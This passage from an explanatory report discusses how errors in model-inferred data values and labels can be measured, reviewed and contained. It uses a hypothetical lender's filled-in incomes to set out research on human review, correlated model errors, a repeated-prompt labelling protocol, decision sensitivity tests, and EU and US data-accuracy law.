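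### What a corrected average leaves uncorrected

The correction gives the lender a good estimate of the rate of false statements, but it leaves the wrong flags in the files. About 475 of the 10,000 applicants are honest but flagged, and the correction doesn't identify them. The lender could therefore still refuse hundreds of people by mistake. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* lists tasks that need individual classifications among the cases its method does not cover.

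Some labels have no agreed answer to check against. Ludwig and colleagues separate concepts that an expert could measure with enough time, such as a bill's topic, from those for which no trusted procedure exists even in principle. "Munchable", the label for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel, came close to the second kind. Defining such a concept as whatever a certain model outputs would make the estimate correct by definition, but a new model would change the concept. If 60% of models and prompts gave a positive relationship and 40% a negative one, it would be unclear what anyone had learned. Examining where the model's labels and several experts' readings differ would at least help to define the term.

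Missing values raise a different problem, because no expert can find Applicant B's true income by reading B's file. The lender could hide the incomes of applicants who reported them, have the model fill those in, and measure the error, but this would only measure the error for people who answered the question. If low earners tend to leave it blank, the model's estimates for them will be too high, and the lender can't tell by how much from the other applicants' incomes. To find out, the lender would have to request payslips from a random sample of the applicants who left the question blank, and those with the most reason to hide a low income might well refuse again.

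## Checks in the workflow and legal duties of accuracy

Statistical correction can give the lender a sound estimate of a rate, but a loan officer can't use it to check whether applicant B's filled-in income is right. Other safeguards act on single records or on the process that produces them, and each catches only some errors.

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Marking filled-in cells and keeping the original blank | Later users who take an estimate for a reported fact | A wrong value that carries the mark |
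| Storing the model version and prompt | Changes that follow a switch of model | Errors that every version makes |
| Linking each value to a source | Invented or miscopied values | A source about the wrong firm; records the model never returned |
| Letting the model abstain | Guesses made without evidence | Confident mistakes |
| Sending uncertain cells to a person | Errors on which the model wavers | Errors it repeats every time; errors the person overlooks |
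| Running several models or prompts | Errors peculiar to one model or wording | Errors they share |
| Fixing the configuration before seeing results | Choosing the prompt that gives the desired answer | Bias in the configuration chosen |

### Records and sources

The lender can mark B's income as filled in by leaving B's entry in the original column blank and putting 47,000 in a second column, with the method, model version, prompt and date beside it. An analyst who finds the table a year later can then drop or replace the estimates. The case for this is mostly common sense, though in the experiments on older imputation methods, a column marking the missing values also helped predictive models.

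Fang and colleagues recommend recording the model version and prompt, but warn that vendors can change a cloud model without notice and that the old version may be impossible to recover. An unchanged model's output can also vary. In a test in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, the probability GPT-4o assigned to one of two answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 over 100 identical requests. The lender should therefore store the reply too. The same paper recommends keeping a fixed set of records with known labels and retesting on them whenever the model changes.

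Source links have better experimental support, and the form of the link matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 values each. The values were presented as a model's extractions from three articles about conservation research, and about 30% were deliberately wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search ranked most relevant, and a third saw a model's explanation of the value.

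| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Values judged correctly | Values accepted | Wrong values missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 72% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 65% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 81% | 87% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that exactly 30% of the values were wrong. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who read an explanation accepted nearly every value, including most of the wrong ones.

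The explanations were unfairly persuasive because the prompt told the model to justify the value, while participants were told that a different AI would check it. A model that argued both for and against a value might do less harm. Still, the result supports showing a loan officer the passage in B's file rather than an explanation of why the figure is right. For lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of a text, showing the full article may be safer than showing an excerpt.

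### Letting the model leave a cell empty

In *NepPlural* (2026), three models had to choose personas for Nepali comments about migration. Their labels scored only about 0.5 out of 1 against human reference labels, but 0.83 to 0.88 on comments where both human annotators had chosen a persona. The models mostly erred by assigning a persona where people saw none. They also agreed with one another, so a check for agreement between them would have accepted the labels.

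Adding an answer such as "cannot judge" lets the model abstain, but the records it leaves blank may not be random. When asked for voters' race, Claude Haiku answered "Unknown" more often for older Black voters, which distorted the age gap. The lender should count "cannot judge" answers by group before dropping those records.

An analyst can also look for uncertainty by asking the model the same question several times. Van Buuren proposes comparing the answers with and without the relevant text. His *resolution ratio* is the share of the variation in the answers that disappears when the model receives the text, and it averaged about 0.8 with the full paragraph. If a model's labels for applicant C vary as much with the loan officer's note as without it, the note has not reduced the model's uncertainty about the label.

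The ratio is zero by definition when all the answers without the text agree, even if the text corrects a unanimous wrong answer, as with the question about "AFC". Comparing the answers with and without the text would reveal the change.

When a model repeats an answer to a hard question, that can be very weak evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed replies that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. On a difficult science test, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so selecting the consistent answers hardly helped. A reviewer who checked only the other 23% of cases would miss about 70% of the errors. Newer models get far more of these questions right, but a lender still has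 to test whether consistent answers are more likely to be correct for its own notes.

### What human reviewers notice

Sending a cell to a person helps only if the person spots the mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do, in a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value "according to the AI", and had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and modelled the wrong ones on real errors by language models. They scored answers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

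People judged about two-thirds of the values correctly. They caught 82% of values with errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that broke one of the rules for what counted, although every screen showed the rules. A loan officer might notice 74,000 in place of 47,000 but miss a gross income where the lender's rule calls for net income.

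Half of the participants had to type in a correction for every value they rejected. This extra work made them miss more errors, but also reject fewer correct values. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

That experiment can't show whether the suggestions made people less accurate, because everyone in it received them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared labels made with and without suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. Grading the model against the assisted labels raised its F1 score by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

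A statistical correction uses a validation sample to measure the model's errors. If the expert reads the sample's 500 files with the model's flags in view, the sample will understate those errors. The expert should label the files before seeing the flags.

A second model used as the reviewer may approve wrong data. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in data taken from ten documents and asked a model to check the data. Swapped rows and columns produced 40 wrong cells. The model flagged none of them and cited page numbers in their support. It also approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. A current model would probably do better, but a lender could repeat this test at little expense on any checker, human or machine.

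A good reviewer also needs the authority to act on the errors they find. The head of the humanities agency noticed that some of ChatGPT's reasons made no sense, but two officials overruled him.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Suppose two models each wrongly approve 10% of the false values they check. If their errors are independent, both will approve the same false value only 1% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

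$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $FA$ is the share of false claims that both models accept, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their error rates on false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 10% and the correlation is 0.3, the two models would both accept 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7%, of the false claims. With a correlation of 1, they would both accept 10%, and the second model would catch none of the errors that the first missed.

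Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on five datasets. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims in their written answers. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both accepted were false.

Pairing models from different families helped little. One test read the models' internal signals instead of their written answers. Pairing across families lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the signals, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two models that are often wrong will share many errors by chance, so the second model's accuracy matters at least as much as who made it.

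Labelling has the same problem. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled 100 items from maths tutoring conversations by the kind of mistake the student had made. The study measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that human raters had settled on. The raters had scored about 0.59 with each other before discussing their differences, so the models were not clearly worse than a single person. But anyone who checked only the models' agreement with one another would have overestimated how reliable the labels were.

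A vote among models can't remove errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

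When every model gets an answer wrong, a vote among them will be wrong too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models he tested failed the same 17 of 330 problems from one maths test. Using better models may not make their errors more independent, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

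*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models and found that they disagreed much more on texts that had also divided human labellers. Disagreement among models is therefore a good reason to send a text to a person for review or to rewrite the categories.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without reference labels. The lender could ask each model separately whether B's income is at least 45,000 and whether it is below 45,000. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong on one of them. But if both models get both questions wrong, neither contradicts itself, and the test finds nothing. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models share ten errors in 100 such pairs of questions, and contradictions expose six of them.

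### The variance-aware protocol

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a preliminary draft dated 21 January 2026, combines many of these checks in one labelling procedure. Researchers define each category with concrete examples, write at least three versions of the prompt, collect repeated replies and, where the stakes justify it, use two model families. They decide in advance how to combine the replies and which results need human review, such as an agreement score (kappa) below 0.4, a near tie or a reply in the wrong format. Two reviewers then label the record independently, and a further step resolves any disagreement.

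For a single label, the recommended version collects 20 replies to each of three to five prompts from each of two models, or 120 to 200 replies per record. Labelling the lender's 10,000 notes would take 1.2 to 2 million replies. The minimum version, with ten replies to each of three prompts from one model, would take 300,000.

The evidence for the protocol is narrower than the protocol's scope. In its main demonstrations, models compared the same two business plans under different conditions. Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of an investor moved the result by 69 percentage points, and a famous backer's endorsement moved it by 12 to 13. These results show that labels can shift this much, but not how often they do, because they come from a single pair of plans. The comparison also has no correct answer, so the demonstrations don't test whether the protocol makes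 labels more accurate.

Repeating prompts averages out the effects of wording but doesn't remove an error common to all of them. Under the protocol, experts therefore also label 5–10% of the records when the model's labels will be used in a regression. The main text gives no calculation to support that range, which can be too low for a small table.

Registering the configuration in advance makes it harder for researchers to pick whichever model and prompt give the result they want, though the registered prompt can still be biased. Fang and colleagues add that researchers should decide before they start how closely the model's labels must agree with expert labels, based on what the later analysis needs.

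The protocol advises against using model labels for high-stakes assessments of individuals, such as hiring, where a person must be accountable. Lenders that use filled-in values anyway need a test when they make a decision.

### Rerunning the decision with other plausible values

The lender only needs to know whether B's income is at least 45,000. It can rerun the decision with a range of plausible incomes and hold back the case if the outcome changes. Suppose the errors in filled-in incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5,000, and the lender tries the middle 90% of the possible values. Two new applicants, E and F, also left the question blank.

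| Applicant | Filled-in income | Plausible range | Outcome | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 47,000 | 38,800–55,200 | Changes | Ask for a payslip |
| E | 61,000 | 52,800–69,200 | Approved throughout | Approve |
| F | 33,000 | 24,800–41,200 | Refused throughout | Ask before refusing |

If the lender used only the figure of 47,000, it would approve B. But the chance that B earns less than 45,000 is about 34%, so roughly one in three such approvals would break the lender's rule. The decision on F is unlikely to change, but the refusal would still be based on an income that F never reported, and asking for a payslip takes little effort.

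The range has to reflect how uncertain the estimate really is. If the lender derives it from repeated replies at a temperature near zero, B's estimated incomes might run only from 46,000 to 48,000, and the case would pass. When the ranges are checked on applicants who reported an income, about 90% should contain the true figure.

The ranges may still be too high for people who withheld a low income, so the lender should also try lowering the whole range. E still passes if every plausible income is 10% lower, but if they are 20% lower, the range starts at 42,200 and the outcome can change. The lender then has to judge whether an overestimate of that size is realistic.

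Under this rule, the lender would hold back every application with a filled-in income between about 36,800 and 53,200, which could be a lot of cases. For a label, it can try the next most likely category, such as "unexplained" in place of "bank error" for applicant C. If several cells are filled in, it should vary them together, because two small errors can change an outcome that neither would change alone. The test protects the decision but doesn't correct the value. The argument for the test is based on the arithmetic of cut-offs, not an experiment, and the test is only as reliable as the ranges it uses.

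### European Union law

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and must be able to show that it complies. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

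These duties apply to B's filled-in income, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person and makes no exception for estimates. Whether the income is inaccurate is more open to dispute. If B earns 44,000, a file that gives B's income as 47,000 is wrong, but if the file labels the 47,000 as an estimate, the lender could argue that it accurately records an estimate.

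In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are personal data, but that whether such data are accurate depends on their purpose. An exam candidate therefore can't use the right of correction to change wrong answers. On that reasoning, B has a good argument that an income figure used to decide on a loan should match B's real income. A label such as "unexplained" is closer to an opinion and harder to challenge. The UK's data protection regulator, which works under a similar law, advises organisations to record inferences as statistically informed guesses and to note where they came from, which is the marking described above.

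Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Under EU regulators' guidelines, a decision counts as solely automated unless someone with the authority to change it is meaningfully involved, so a loan decision would still fall under Article 22 if the loan officer approved whatever appeared on the screen.

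In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a solely automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to an income figure that a language model fills in, if that figure determines whether an applicant gets a loan. But the case concerned a score predicting repayment, and the Court did not decide whether a single input counts.

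Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, and the operations it regulates include labelling, cleaning and enrichment. To the best extent possible, the data must be free of errors and complete for their purpose. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so Article 10 would apply to incomes inferred by a model in the table used to train a lender's credit-scoring system.

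It would not cover an income that a model fills in later, when B applies, because that income is an input, not training data. Article 26 requires the lender to ensure that inputs under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative, which is a looser standard than accuracy. People could also dispute whether a tool that only fills in incomes is itself high-risk. The Act exempts some tools that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people.

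As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Because the date may have changed, a lender should check the current consolidated version of the Act rather than rely on the 2024 text alone.

### United States law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires consumer reporting agencies, which assemble or evaluate information about people for lenders and others, to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". If a consumer disputes an item, the agency must generally investigate within 30 days and correct or delete any information that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify. These duties apply to an inferred income if it appears in such an agency's report, and a model's guess with no source would be hard to verify.

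If the lender fills in B's income for its own decision, these duties generally don't apply, because the lender is not acting as a reporting agency. Whether they apply to data companies that sell estimated incomes is disputed. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that would have treated many sellers of income data as reporting agencies, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives B some protection by requiring a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or explain how to request them. If the lender gave "insufficient income" as a reason, that would alert B to an income figure that B never supplied.

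The Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025, replacing the previous administration's rules. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal, though they can grant waivers. An inferred value is covered if it is a principal basis for such a decision. Whether it is can be disputed, since an official can describe a label as only an "intermediary step", as Justin Fox described ChatGPT's answers about humanities grants.

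The Privacy Act of 1974 is older and has the force of statute. An agency that uses its records to make a determination about a person must keep those records as accurate, relevant, timely and complete as fairness reasonably requires. The Act has no exception for inferred values, so it could cover a label that sent a recruit to the wrong training course, if the agency files the label under the recruit's name. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, not companies, so a contractor could not use it to challenge a wrong contract value or a "munchable" label.
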